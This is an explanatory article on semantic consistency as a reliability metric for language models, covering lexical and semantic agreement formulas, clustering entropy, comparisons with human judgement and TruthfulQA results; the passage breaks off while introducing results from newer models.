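# Semantic consistency as a reliability metric for large language models

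## What does it mean for a language model to answer consistently?

Semantic consistency measures how much a language model's answers agree in meaning when the same question is worded differently. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) proposed it in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* as a way to test models that reply in free text. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so a small change in the wording of a question can change the entire answer.

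*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of contradictory answers to reworded questions from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small conversational model. Asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun, the model answered that this happens at perihelion, around 3 January. Asked at what point the Earth is nearest to the Sun, it answered aphelion, around 4 July, which is when the Earth is farthest away. In the other example, about American law, the model answered that the victim in a domestic violence case cannot drop the charges once a prosecutor is involved. When the researchers put the question in the passive voice, it answered that the victim can, by filing a motion to dismiss.

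A reader who knows neither astronomy nor law can still see that the two answers in each pair cannot both be true. Much of the appeal of measuring consistency is that it requires no answer key.

Consistency is agreement among a model's answers to prompts that mean the same thing. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a question together with its rewordings forms a paraphrase set. The word "consistency" has other uses, and the survey *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) found no commonly agreed definition in the field.

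### Accuracy, sources and repeated sampling

Consistent answers can still be false. A model that answered July to both questions about the Sun would be consistent but wrong both times. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) studied this kind of error with *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror or crack your knuckles a lot. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and politics. Models that learn to imitate human writing may also learn its misconceptions, so Lin and colleagues expected them to repeat these false answers when the questions were reworded. When they reworded the questions, the models' truthfulness scores changed little. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

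A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions in TruthfulQA would count as perfectly truthful and would be perfectly consistent. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also scored whether answers were informative.

A model's average accuracy can stay stable when questions are reworded, even if its results on many individual questions change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including the GPT-4.1 generation. They found that accuracy typically varied by no more than five percentage points between wordings, while up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. The questions a model got wrong after rewording were offset by others it newly got right.

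In research on summarisation, "factual consistency" usually means that a summary agrees with its source document. Semantic consistency, as used here, means that a model's outputs agree with one another. Novikova and colleagues also list logical forms of consistency, for example that a model should give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation.

The remaining distinction, between rewording a prompt and repeating it, depends on how a model turns probabilities into text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a decoding method selects one. Greedy decoding selects the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

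*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold *p*. The method discards all other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and a model is about to name a month, with a probability of 0.60 on January, 0.35 on July and the rest spread over the other ten. The method keeps only January and July, and after rescaling, the model outputs January about 63% of the time and July about 37%. Greedy decoding would output January every time. Holtzman and colleagues wanted the randomness because methods that search for the most probable text tend to produce bland passages that get stuck in loops.

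A model using nucleus sampling can give two incompatible answers to the same prompt. If a researcher samples one answer to each wording in a paraphrase set, some of the disagreement will come from the wording and some from random sampling. According to *Consistency in Language Models*, sampling at high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, can artificially inflate inconsistency. The two kinds of variation are nonetheless often grouped together. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, classes both stability across paraphrases and stability under random sampling as "consistency metrics", and describes one score that can pool agreement over ten prompts and five random seeds.

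Greedy decoding removes the variation caused by random sampling, which Lin and colleagues, in their main task, and Faghih and colleagues both avoided. But it introduces its own distortion, because when two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial change of wording can switch the output from one to the other. The output doesn't show how close the probabilities were.

### Counting identical answers

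Raj, Rosati and Majumdar generalised a measure from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021). Researchers were then asking whether language models could serve as knowledge bases, stores of facts that people could query in ordinary language. A knowledge base would be of little use if it named a different television network depending on whether the user wrote "premiered on" or "originally aired on".

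BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT fill in a blank in a sentence, so Elazar and colleagues built a dataset of fill-in-the-blank prompts, ParaRel, with 328 patterns for 38 relations. A relation links two things, such as a person and a birthplace, and each pattern is one way of wording it. Each relation has between 2 and 20 patterns, with an average of 8.63. The team began with one existing pattern per relation, then added rewordings from an earlier dataset, from Wikipedia sentences and from their own knowledge of English. Two other experts corrected the result. A faulty paraphrase would make a consistent model look inconsistent. When graduate students judged a sample of the patterns, they agreed that they were paraphrases 95.5% of the time.

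Three restrictions kept the scoring simple. The team used only facts whose answer is a single token. They limited the models to a list of candidate answers for each relation, so that a prompt about a birthplace could yield only places that occur as answers in the data. They also scored consistency only on the 31 relations in which each subject has one right answer. With a relation such as "shares a border with", a model could answer Albania to one wording of a prompt about Greece and Bulgaria to another, and be right both times.

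The score is the share of pairs of answers that are identical. In the notation of the 2022 paper:

$$\mathrm{Cons}_{\mathrm{lex}}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{I}(y_i = y_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of wordings in the paraphrase set, $Y$ is the set of answers, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the answers to wordings $i$ and $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}(y_i = y_j)$ is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different wordings, so dividing by $n(n-1)$ gives a score between 0 and 1. Counting each pair in both orders does not change the score. The subscript stands for "lexical", because the comparison is between words.

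Elazar and colleagues published some of BERT-large's answers to three patterns each. The formula scores them as follows.

| Fact | Answers to three wordings | Right answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | Amsterdam | 0 |
| Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan, Renault, Renault | Nissan | 0.33 |
| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | Yahoo | 1 |
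| Capital of Wales | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | Cardiff | 1 |

Averaged over the relations, BERT-large had a consistency of 61.1%, the highest of the seven models, and an accuracy of 48.1% on the original wordings. ALBERT-base was the least consistent, at 49.8%. Scores varied widely between relations, with BERT-large reaching 92% on capitals and 44% on ownership. The candidate lists made the task easier, so consistency would probably have been lower if the models had been free to output any word.

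The same experiment shows how much measured accuracy depends on wording. BERT-large gave the right answer with at least one pattern for 65.7% of the facts, but with all the patterns for only 29.5%. Its accuracy of 48.1% lies between these figures because it was measured with one pattern per relation, and a different choice of pattern could have changed it.

Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject of the prompt and always gives the most common answer for the relation. It scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy, so a perfectly consistent system can still get most answers wrong. Training can also make a model more consistent but less accurate. In one variant of an experiment on improving consistency, the team trained BERT-base to give matching predictions without the ordinary language training they otherwise ran alongside. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%,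 and accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

A language model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, translated ParaRel to cover 46 languages and found that a multilingual version of BERT was about as consistent in Japanese (52%) as in English (53%), but less accurate (15% versus 35%). Part of the Japanese consistency came from the model wrongly predicting the same frequent token regardless of the paraphrase.

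Still, these models were more consistent on facts they could retrieve. Elazar and colleagues separated the facts for which at least one pattern had drawn the right answer from those for which none had. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on the first group and 48.1% (by coincidence the same figure as its accuracy) on the second. If anything, this division understates the gap, since a model that varies its answers has more chances of hitting the right one. But nearly half of BERT-large's pairs of answers matched even on facts where it never found the right answer, so consistent answers can still be wrong.

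Larger models did somewhat better on the same kind of test. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) reports a consistency of 60% for BERT-large, 67% for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, and 71% for LLaMA with 65 billion, measured on ParaRel after removing ambiguous entries.

### From single words to free text

Exact matching works for ParaRel because every answer is one word from a fixed list and only one entry is right, so two different words nearly always mean two different claims. It still fails sometimes. Hagström and colleagues point out that the candidates for birthplace include both Glasgow and Scotland, and those for field of work include both biology and science. A model that answers Glasgow to one wording and Scotland to another has not contradicted itself. Elazar and colleagues explicitly treat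 a city and its country as compatible, so these answers are consistent under their initial definition, but their matching rule counts them as a disagreement.

In free text, answers that agree usually differ in wording. After the further training that Raj, Gupta and colleagues tested in 2025, the Llama model answered one wording of the question about the Sun with January and a figure for the difference in distance. It answered the other with perihelion, in early January. These answers agree, but the lexical formula scores them 0, the same as the original pair with January and July, so it cannot tell a consistent model from an inconsistent one in this case.

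Some later work tried to fix this by counting shared words instead of requiring identical answers. That can cause the opposite error, where contradictory answers are rated as consistent. For example, "The victim can drop the charges" and "the victim cannot drop the charges" share every word but one.

To address this gap, Raj and colleagues in 2022 kept the average over pairs but replaced the test for identical answers with an agreement function, a rule or model that scores how far two answers agree in meaning. They applied this measure to the answers models gave to paraphrased TruthfulQA questions under both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling.

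Raj and colleagues, who presented their work at the ML Safety Workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, argued that consistency is a safety matter. Without it, they wrote, "we cannot ensure the safety" of language models, because nobody can be certain how a model will respond to inputs that mean the same as examples already seen. Developers can test only some of the ways people might phrase a request. If a model treats equivalent wordings alike, a result on one of them, good or bad, is evidence about the others. Otherwise, a user may get a dangerous answer from a phrasing that no one tested. Consistency alone does not make a model safe, since a model that gives the same harmful advice for every wording of a request is fully consistent.

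## How is agreement in meaning scored, and does the score match human judgement?

In the formula that Raj and colleagues proposed in 2022, an agreement function $f$ stands where the lexical formula tests for identical answers:

$$\mathrm{Cons}_{\mathrm{sem}}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j)$$

The function $f$ returns a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers. The lexical score is the special case in which $f$ returns 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others.

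Suppose a researcher asks a model, in four different wordings, what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and gets these answers:

1. Nothing happens.
2. Nothing happens.
3. They pass through you harmlessly.
4. A watermelon grows in your stomach.

Four answers form six pairs. Only answers 1 and 2 are identical, so exact matching gives 1/6, or 0.17. A function that recognised equivalent meanings would also match answer 3 with both of them, which gives 3/6, or 0.5. Neither score shows which answer is false.

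### Agreement functions

In practice, $f$ has to be estimated, usually with another language model. Raj and colleagues compared four semantic functions with two lexical ones.

Their paraphrase detector estimates the probability that two sentences mean the same thing, and counts them as paraphrases if it is above 0.8. They built it by training DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some of them paraphrases and some not. Earlier detectors tended to treat any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases, including "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A BERT model trained on an older set of question pairs classified only 33% of the PAWS pairs from the same source correctly. Further training on PAWS raised this to 85%. But free-text answers often agree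 in meaning while using different words. Answers 1 and 3 about the watermelon seeds agree without sharing a word, and PAWS has few pairs like that.

Two more functions use a classifier trained to judge whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "nothing happens, and the seeds contain vitamins" entails "nothing happens", but not the reverse. Since the formula counts each pair in both orders, such a pair scores one half for entailment. For contradiction, a lower score means a more consistent model. A pair of answers about different aspects of a question may count towards neither score, so the two scores need not add up to one.

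The 2022 paper names DeBERTa v2 xxlarge as its entailment classifier in the main text but DeBERTa base, a much smaller model, in the appendix. Anyone trying to reproduce the entailment scores would have to guess which model produced them.

The fourth semantic function is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed for evaluating translations and image captions. It represents each token as a vector that depends on the surrounding words, then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Suppose the first text has $m$ tokens with vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$, and the second has $l$ tokens with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_l$, all scaled to length one:

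$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \, (u_i \cdot v_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \max_{i} \, (u_i \cdot v_j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$R$ is the average best match for the tokens of the first text, $P$ is the same average for the second, and $F$ combines them. $F$ measures similarity, which is not quite the same as agreement, so the two contradictory answers about dropping charges would still score highly.

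The lexical functions are ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two answers share, and named-entity overlap, which does the same for the names of people, places and organisations. The watermelon answers contain no names for named-entity overlap to compare.

### Groups of equivalent answers

In a follow-up, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, added a measure that sorts the answers into groups instead of averaging over pairs. They had a language model condense each answer to a few words. For each pair of short answers, they then gave a second model, Flan-T5-XL, the question and both answers, and asked whether the answers were the same. These verdicts determine the groups, and the score is the clustering entropy:

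$$H = -\sum_{k} \frac{|C_k|}{n} \log_2 \frac{|C_k|}{n}$$

Here $|C_k|$ is the number of answers in group $k$. The entropy is 0 when all answers fall in one group and rises as they spread out, so lower entropy means more consistent answers. The watermelon answers form a group of three and a group of one, which contribute 0.31 and 0.50 bits, for a total of 0.81 bits.

The table shows every way in which four answers can divide into groups.

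| Sizes of the groups | Average over pairs | Clustering entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2, 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

Both measures put the five cases in the same order, so with four answers, entropy ranks questions exactly as the pairwise average does, provided both use the same judgements of which answers agree. With more answers, the two rankings can differ. For example, six answers split 3 and 3 have the same pairwise average as six split 4, 1 and 1, but a lower entropy.

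The idea comes from semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) developed in *Semantic Uncertainty* to estimate how uncertain a model is about an answer. They sampled several answers to the same prompt and grouped two answers only if each entailed the other. Before comparing the answers, they attached the question to each one, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own and so entails nothing.

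Kuhn and colleagues also weighted each meaning by the probability that the model assigned to it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits if these count as three separate answers (0.94 with the natural logarithms used in the paper). Merging the two Paris answers reduces it to 0.47 bits. A researcher who had only the three texts and counted each once would get 0.92 bits after merging, which makes the model look much less certain than it is.

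Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. For these models, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the share of answers in each group, which is the same formula as clustering entropy, and found that it performed about as well as the original. Semantic entropy still measures how answers vary when a prompt is repeated, whereas clustering entropy applied to a paraphrase set measures how they vary when the prompt is reworded.

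The maximum entropy for $n$ answers is $\log_2 n$, reached when every answer has its own group. It is 2 bits for four answers and 3.3 bits for ten, so ignoring the number of answers can reverse a comparison. For text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, the 2023 study gives an entropy of 1.4 bits across paraphrases and 1.6 bits when only the sampling temperature changed. By these figures, rewording the prompt caused less inconsistency than changing the temperature. The paraphrase detector gave the opposite result, with 54% agreement across paraphrases and 82% across temperatures. Each question had four paraphrases, but the temperature runs must have included more answers, since some models reached 3.2 bits there, which requires at least nine.

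Dividing by $\log_2 n$ would put both figures on a scale from 0 to 1, but small sets of answers would still miss some of the variation. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared count-based entropy from small samples with an estimate from 100 answers. The small samples underestimated entropy on average because they missed rarer meanings.

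### Comparison with human judgement

The 2022 paper's abstract describes the semantic metrics as "considerably more consistent" than lexical ones and presents this as a point in their favour. But a higher score does not make a metric better. A function that always returned 1 would be useless, even though it would rate every model as perfectly consistent.

*Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that when an entailment classifier compared samples of code, it put all the samples for a prompt into one group for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts. The resulting scores were barely better than chance at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code.

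BERTScore has a milder version of the problem. It gave the highest scores of any function in the 2022 experiments, but they ranged only from 86% to 92% across ten combinations of model and decoding method, while the paraphrase detector's scores ranged from 5% to 62%. Zhang and colleagues had observed that BERTScore uses only a small part of its possible range, perhaps because of how the token vectors are arranged. To correct for this, they measure the average score $b$ of randomly paired sentences and replace each score $s$ with $(s - b)/(1 - b)$. If $b$ were 0.83, 0.86 would become 0.18 and 0.92 would become 0.53. This makes the differences easier to read but does not change the ranking of models.

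A more useful test is whether a metric agrees with people. In 2022, Raj and colleagues asked three volunteers to label 903 pairs of answers, drawn from 100 questions, as consistent or inconsistent. The volunteers largely agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. This statistic compares the observed rate of agreement, $P_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

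Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.84 means that the raters agreed 92% of the time.

The researchers compared the metrics with these labels using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no overall relation and −1 if the order is reversed. If people ranked five questions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for consistency and a metric ranked them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation would be 0.8. Only the order counts, so BERTScore's narrow range does not lower its correlation.

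| Measure | Correlation with people, 2022 | Correlation with people, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering entropy | not tested | 0.83 |
| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | not tested |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Named-entity overlap | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The contradiction score had a correlation of −0.28 with human judgement in 2022. A negative correlation is expected, but this one is weak, probably because answers can differ in meaning without contradicting each other.

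Entailment scores correlated clearly better with human judgement than word overlap did in both the 2022 and 2023 studies. The second study again used three volunteers and 100 questions, with a kappa of 0.9, but a different model, so the two studies together are more convincing than one alone. But each set of correlations rests on the answers of a single model. The 2022 study used OPT-2.7B, a small model, with greedy decoding, and the 2023 study used text-davinci-003. Neither paper specifies whether the correlations use individual pairs or averages for each question, and averages usually give higher figures.

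Raj and colleagues' 2022 paper recommended the paraphrase detector over BERTScore, although its figures show that the two matched people's labels equally well. They preferred the detector because similar answers can still be inconsistent and because BERTScore changed little from model to model.

The published correlation of 0.83 between entropy and human ratings of consistency evidently omits a minus sign, since lower entropy means more consistency. Entropy and the pairwise average rank sets of four answers in the same order, so entropy's lead over entailment probably comes from how the answers were compared. The prompt to Flan-T5-XL contained the question, shortened answers and six worked examples.

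### Ratings of resampled answers

*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found no such advantage for semantic measures. The researchers recruited 2,976 participants to rate pairs of answers from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). The answers came from three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, each of which answered about a third of 100 prompts, ten times per prompt. At least five people rated each pair of different answers, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

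The correlations with these ratings were 0.71 for BERTScore, 0.73 for ROUGE and 0.74 for BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that represents a whole sentence as one vector, reached 0.75. ROUGE and BLEU, which compare words, matched the ratings about as well as the two measures that compare meaning.

Half the prompts were questions about short stories, from the CoQA dataset, and half were real messages from users to chatbots. All the measures did worse on the real messages. For two of the three models, correlations were between 0.82 and 0.91 on the story questions but between 0.58 and 0.70 on the users' messages. For the third, they were no higher than 0.66 on either. Wu and colleagues suspect that researchers have relied too much on artificial test sets when developing their metrics.

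Differences in prompts and rating scales explain much of the conflict with the earlier studies. Wu and colleagues never reworded a prompt. Answers to a repeated prompt tend to reuse the same phrasing, so when the words change, the meaning has often changed too. Only 756 of the 1,000 answers were distinct, and any reasonable measure gives identical answers the highest score. When a question is reworded, its answers may pick up the new wording while keeping the same meaning, so counting shared words should fail. Wu and colleagues' raters were also told to give a 1 to sentences that shared only a topic and a 2 to those that shared some details, and word overlap is a fair guide to both. The volunteers in the earlier studies instead had to decide whether two answers were equivalent.

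Semantic measures may well match human judgement better than lexical ones do for reworded questions, but the evidence for this is three volunteers' labels on answers from one model at a time. The larger study did not test a paraphrase detector, and it used entailment only as part of semantic entropy, which matched the ratings less well than the Universal Sentence Encoder did. None of these studies compared the full set of measures on reworded versions of real users' prompts.

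### Errors in the agreement function

Any mistake in the agreement function carries over into the consistency score, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge. A test in their appendix gives some idea of the size of the problem. They ran the paraphrase detector on the questions in their dataset after removing by hand every rewording they did not consider a true paraphrase. An ideal detector would have scored the remaining paraphrases at 100%, but theirs scored them at 92.42%. The figure before the manual check was 93.34%. They had also used the detector to shortlist the questions, so it may do worse on answers.

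Errors of this kind compress the scale. Suppose that a detector misses 8% of the pairs that agree and wrongly matches 8% of those that do not. A model whose true consistency is $c$ then gets a score of

$$0.92c + 0.08(1 - c) = 0.08 + 0.84c$$

A perfectly consistent model would score 0.92 and a completely inconsistent one 0.08. The ranking of models would stay the same, but only if the error rates were equal for all of them.

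Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment method by hand and found it about 93% accurate on trivia answers and 95% on answers to CoQA questions. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical and the method's accuracy fell to 61%. A consistency score is therefore least dependable for models that often give nonsensical answers.

Entailment-based grouping can separate answers that mean the same thing and merge answers that don't. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for this kind of grouping, and most of the errors separated answers with the same meaning, such as differently worded admissions of not knowing. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong. Kuhn and colleagues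 compare each new answer only with the first member of each group, so a single error can affect several answers. They note that the groups can depend on the order of comparison.

Whether two answers agree in meaning sometimes depends on what the user wanted to know. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others. Their method put these answers in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain, though the difference probably did not matter for that question.

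More recently, Faghih and colleagues checked reworded questions by combining a language model's verdict with two-way entailment, and human annotators agreed with the result on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 98.0% for TruthfulQA questions. Answers are harder to judge because nobody wrote them to be equivalent. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model scored how closely sets of five answers to questions about images agreed in meaning. Its score matched that of two human experts for 66% of the sets and was within one point for 91%.

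## How consistent are models on TruthfulQA, and is consistency a sign of accuracy?

Raj and colleagues built their paraphrase sets by rewording the 817 TruthfulQA questions with three generators: docT5query, a model designed to predict the searches that a document would answer; a paraphrasing model with controls on output quality; and GPT-3, prompted with a few examples. These produced 8,956 candidates, about 11 per question. The researchers kept the six candidates per question that their paraphrase detector rated highest, then removed by hand any they did not consider true paraphrases. That left 3,962, nearly five per question.

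They tested four OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters on these questions, using both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling. They also tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, but only on a random sample of 100 questions.

They scored accuracy with two of TruthfulQA's automatic metrics. The benchmark lists true and false reference answers for each question, and an answer counts as accurate if it is closer to a true one than to any false one. The first metric measures closeness with ROUGE-1 and the second with BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human ratings of text. Neither checks facts, and a meaningless answer could pass about half the time. The accuracy scores are identical with and without the manual filtering of paraphrases, so they probably describe answers to the original questions only.

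| Model | Decoding | Accuracy, ROUGE-1 (%) | Accuracy, BLEURT (%) | Paraphrase score (%) | Entailment score (%) | Contradiction score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | greedy | 40.0 | 50.0 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 |
| OPT-350M | greedy | 41.6 | 50.3 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | greedy | 36.5 | 49.2 | 30.6 | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | greedy | 35.2 | 43.6 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3 | greedy | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 42.5 | 11.3 |
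| OPT-125M | sampling | 41.9 | 50.7 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 36.7 |
| OPT-2.7B | sampling | 40.0 | 48.9 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 36.7 |
| GPT-3 | sampling | 56.3 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 32.0 | 14.1 |

### Larger models

Raj and colleagues concluded that models generally become more consistent as they grow. Within the OPT family, how well this holds depends on the agreement function. The paraphrase score rises by ten points from the smallest model to the largest, with a dip at 350 million parameters. The entailment score, which matched human judgement better, rises by only 1.3 points, and contradictions become slightly more common. GPT-3, which is larger still, is far more consistent on every measure, but OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, and it answered fewer questions.

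Later results support the conclusion better than the original ones did. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models, on TruthfulQA. They labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted the paraphrase sets in which the labels conflicted. The share of conflicting sets generally fell as model size increased, though not at every step. It was 41% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 39% at 1.7 billion, 47% at 4 billion, 31% at 8 billion and 26% at both 14 and 32 billion.

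The same models usually became more consistent on TruthfulQA when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings received different labels fell from 15% to 8%. But reasoning does not help on every benchmark. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, a follow-up by the same team, evaluated Qwen-3 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording by an average of 10.9 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by only 3.0 points.

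In 2022, the larger OPT models were also less truthful than the smaller ones, as Lin and colleagues had found with other models when they introduced the benchmark. Among the newer Qwen-3 models, accuracy on TruthfulQA instead rises with size, from 20% at 0.6 billion parameters to 65% at 32 billion. Even in the 2022 table, the largest model is the most accurate.

### Rewording and random sampling

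Sampling had a larger effect than model size. OPT-2.7B's paraphrase score fell from 37.6% under greedy decoding to 14.2% under nucleus sampling, while GPT-3's fell from 62.2% to 54.0%. Raj and colleagues called the decoding method the biggest contributor to inconsistency. But the sampled answers also came from differently worded questions, so the lower scores reflect variation from both wording and sampling.

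*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* separates the effect of rewording a question from random variation between answers. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks, including 102 from TruthfulQA. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times. On TruthfulQA, pairs of Qwen-3 8B's answers to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The second figure also includes random variation, so rewording added about 11 percentage points. Rewording increased disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the exception, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so its answers had little room to differ in correctness.

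Wording therefore matters more than sampling for these models. The OPT results may differ because small models spread their probability over more continuations, so sampling often produces unrelated answers. The measures also differ. The 2022 scores count two wrong answers with different meanings as a disagreement, but a comparison of correctness treats them as the same, so it misses some of the variation that sampling causes.

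Greedy decoding does not remove all random variation in practice. Correctness changed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases between repeated greedy runs with the same wording, because the software that runs the models does not always produce identical output from the same input. Correctness changed in up to 16.4% of cases when the wording was different.

### Are consistency and accuracy related?

The 2022 paper claims that consistency and accuracy do not correlate, based on OPT-2.7B's answers under greedy decoding. The volunteers' consistency labels had a correlation of −0.10 with each of the two accuracy metrics, and the entailment score had correlations of −0.25 and −0.22 with them.

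Results from one weak model cannot support a general claim about whether consistency is a sign of accuracy. The accuracy metrics were also poor. They are supposed to measure the same thing, but their correlation with each other was only 0.48, and that much noise could hide a moderate relationship between consistency and accuracy. The OPT models' BLEURT accuracy stayed between 44% and 51%, about what meaningless text might achieve.

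Consistency and accuracy also cannot be completely independent, because accuracy sets a minimum for consistency. Suppose that each question has one right meaning and that researchers draw wordings at random from a large pool. Let $a$ be the share of the wordings of a question that a model answers correctly. Two random wordings then both get right answers with probability $a^2$, and two right answers must agree. Averaging over all questions gives

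$$\mathrm{Cons}_{\mathrm{sem}} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[a^2] \;=\; A^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a) \;\geq\; A^2$$

where $A$ is the model's overall accuracy and $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is the variance of $a$ between questions. An accuracy of 0.95 forces a consistency of at least 0.90, whereas an accuracy of 0.40 forces only 0.16. A weak model therefore has much more room to be inconsistent.

The inequality also means that accuracy cannot exceed the square root of consistency. For example, a model with a consistency of 0.25 has an accuracy of at most 0.5. Finding this limit does not require an answer key. However, high consistency does not guarantee high accuracy.

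Some of the 2022 scores fall below this limit. Under sampling, OPT-125M had a ROUGE-1 accuracy of 41.9%, which would require a consistency of at least 18%, or about 12% with five wordings per question, but the paraphrase detector gave 6.2%. If the model was about as accurate on the rewordings as on the original questions, either the accuracy metric counted too many wrong answers as correct, the detector missed many answers that agreed, or many questions had several right answers with different meanings. All three are plausible, and each would weaken the measured relationship between consistency and accuracy.

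Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, used similar algebra to separate errors of language from errors of reasoning. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems with two possible answers. In one, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the model has to decide whether the news that it fell in the gutter makes a strike more or less likely. Their measure is the probability that a model is either right on both of two wordings or wrong on both:

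$$P_C = \mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[(1-a)^2]$$

With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always agree, so $P_C$ is the model's consistency. At 80% accuracy, $P_C$ can be anywhere from 0.68 to 1. It is 0.68 if the model gets 80% of the wordings of every problem right, in which case all its errors depend on wording. It is 1 if the model gets every wording of 80% of the problems right and every wording of the rest wrong, so that none of its errors depend on wording.

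The measure also shows how much of the variance in correctness comes from wording. The total variance is $A(1-A)$, and the part due to wording is $(1-P_C)/2$. For a model with 80% accuracy and a $P_C$ of 0.9, the total is 0.16 and the part due to wording is 0.05, or 31%. None of the models Srikanth and colleagues tested had both high accuracy and high consistency.

### Results from newer models

Faghih and colleagues provide much better data. They sampled 511 TruthfulQA questions, checked the paraphrases for equivalence and used greedy decoding. Four language models labeled each answer, and a label counted only if at least three of them agreed. This is probably why the results cover only 343 to 419 questions for each of the 13 models.

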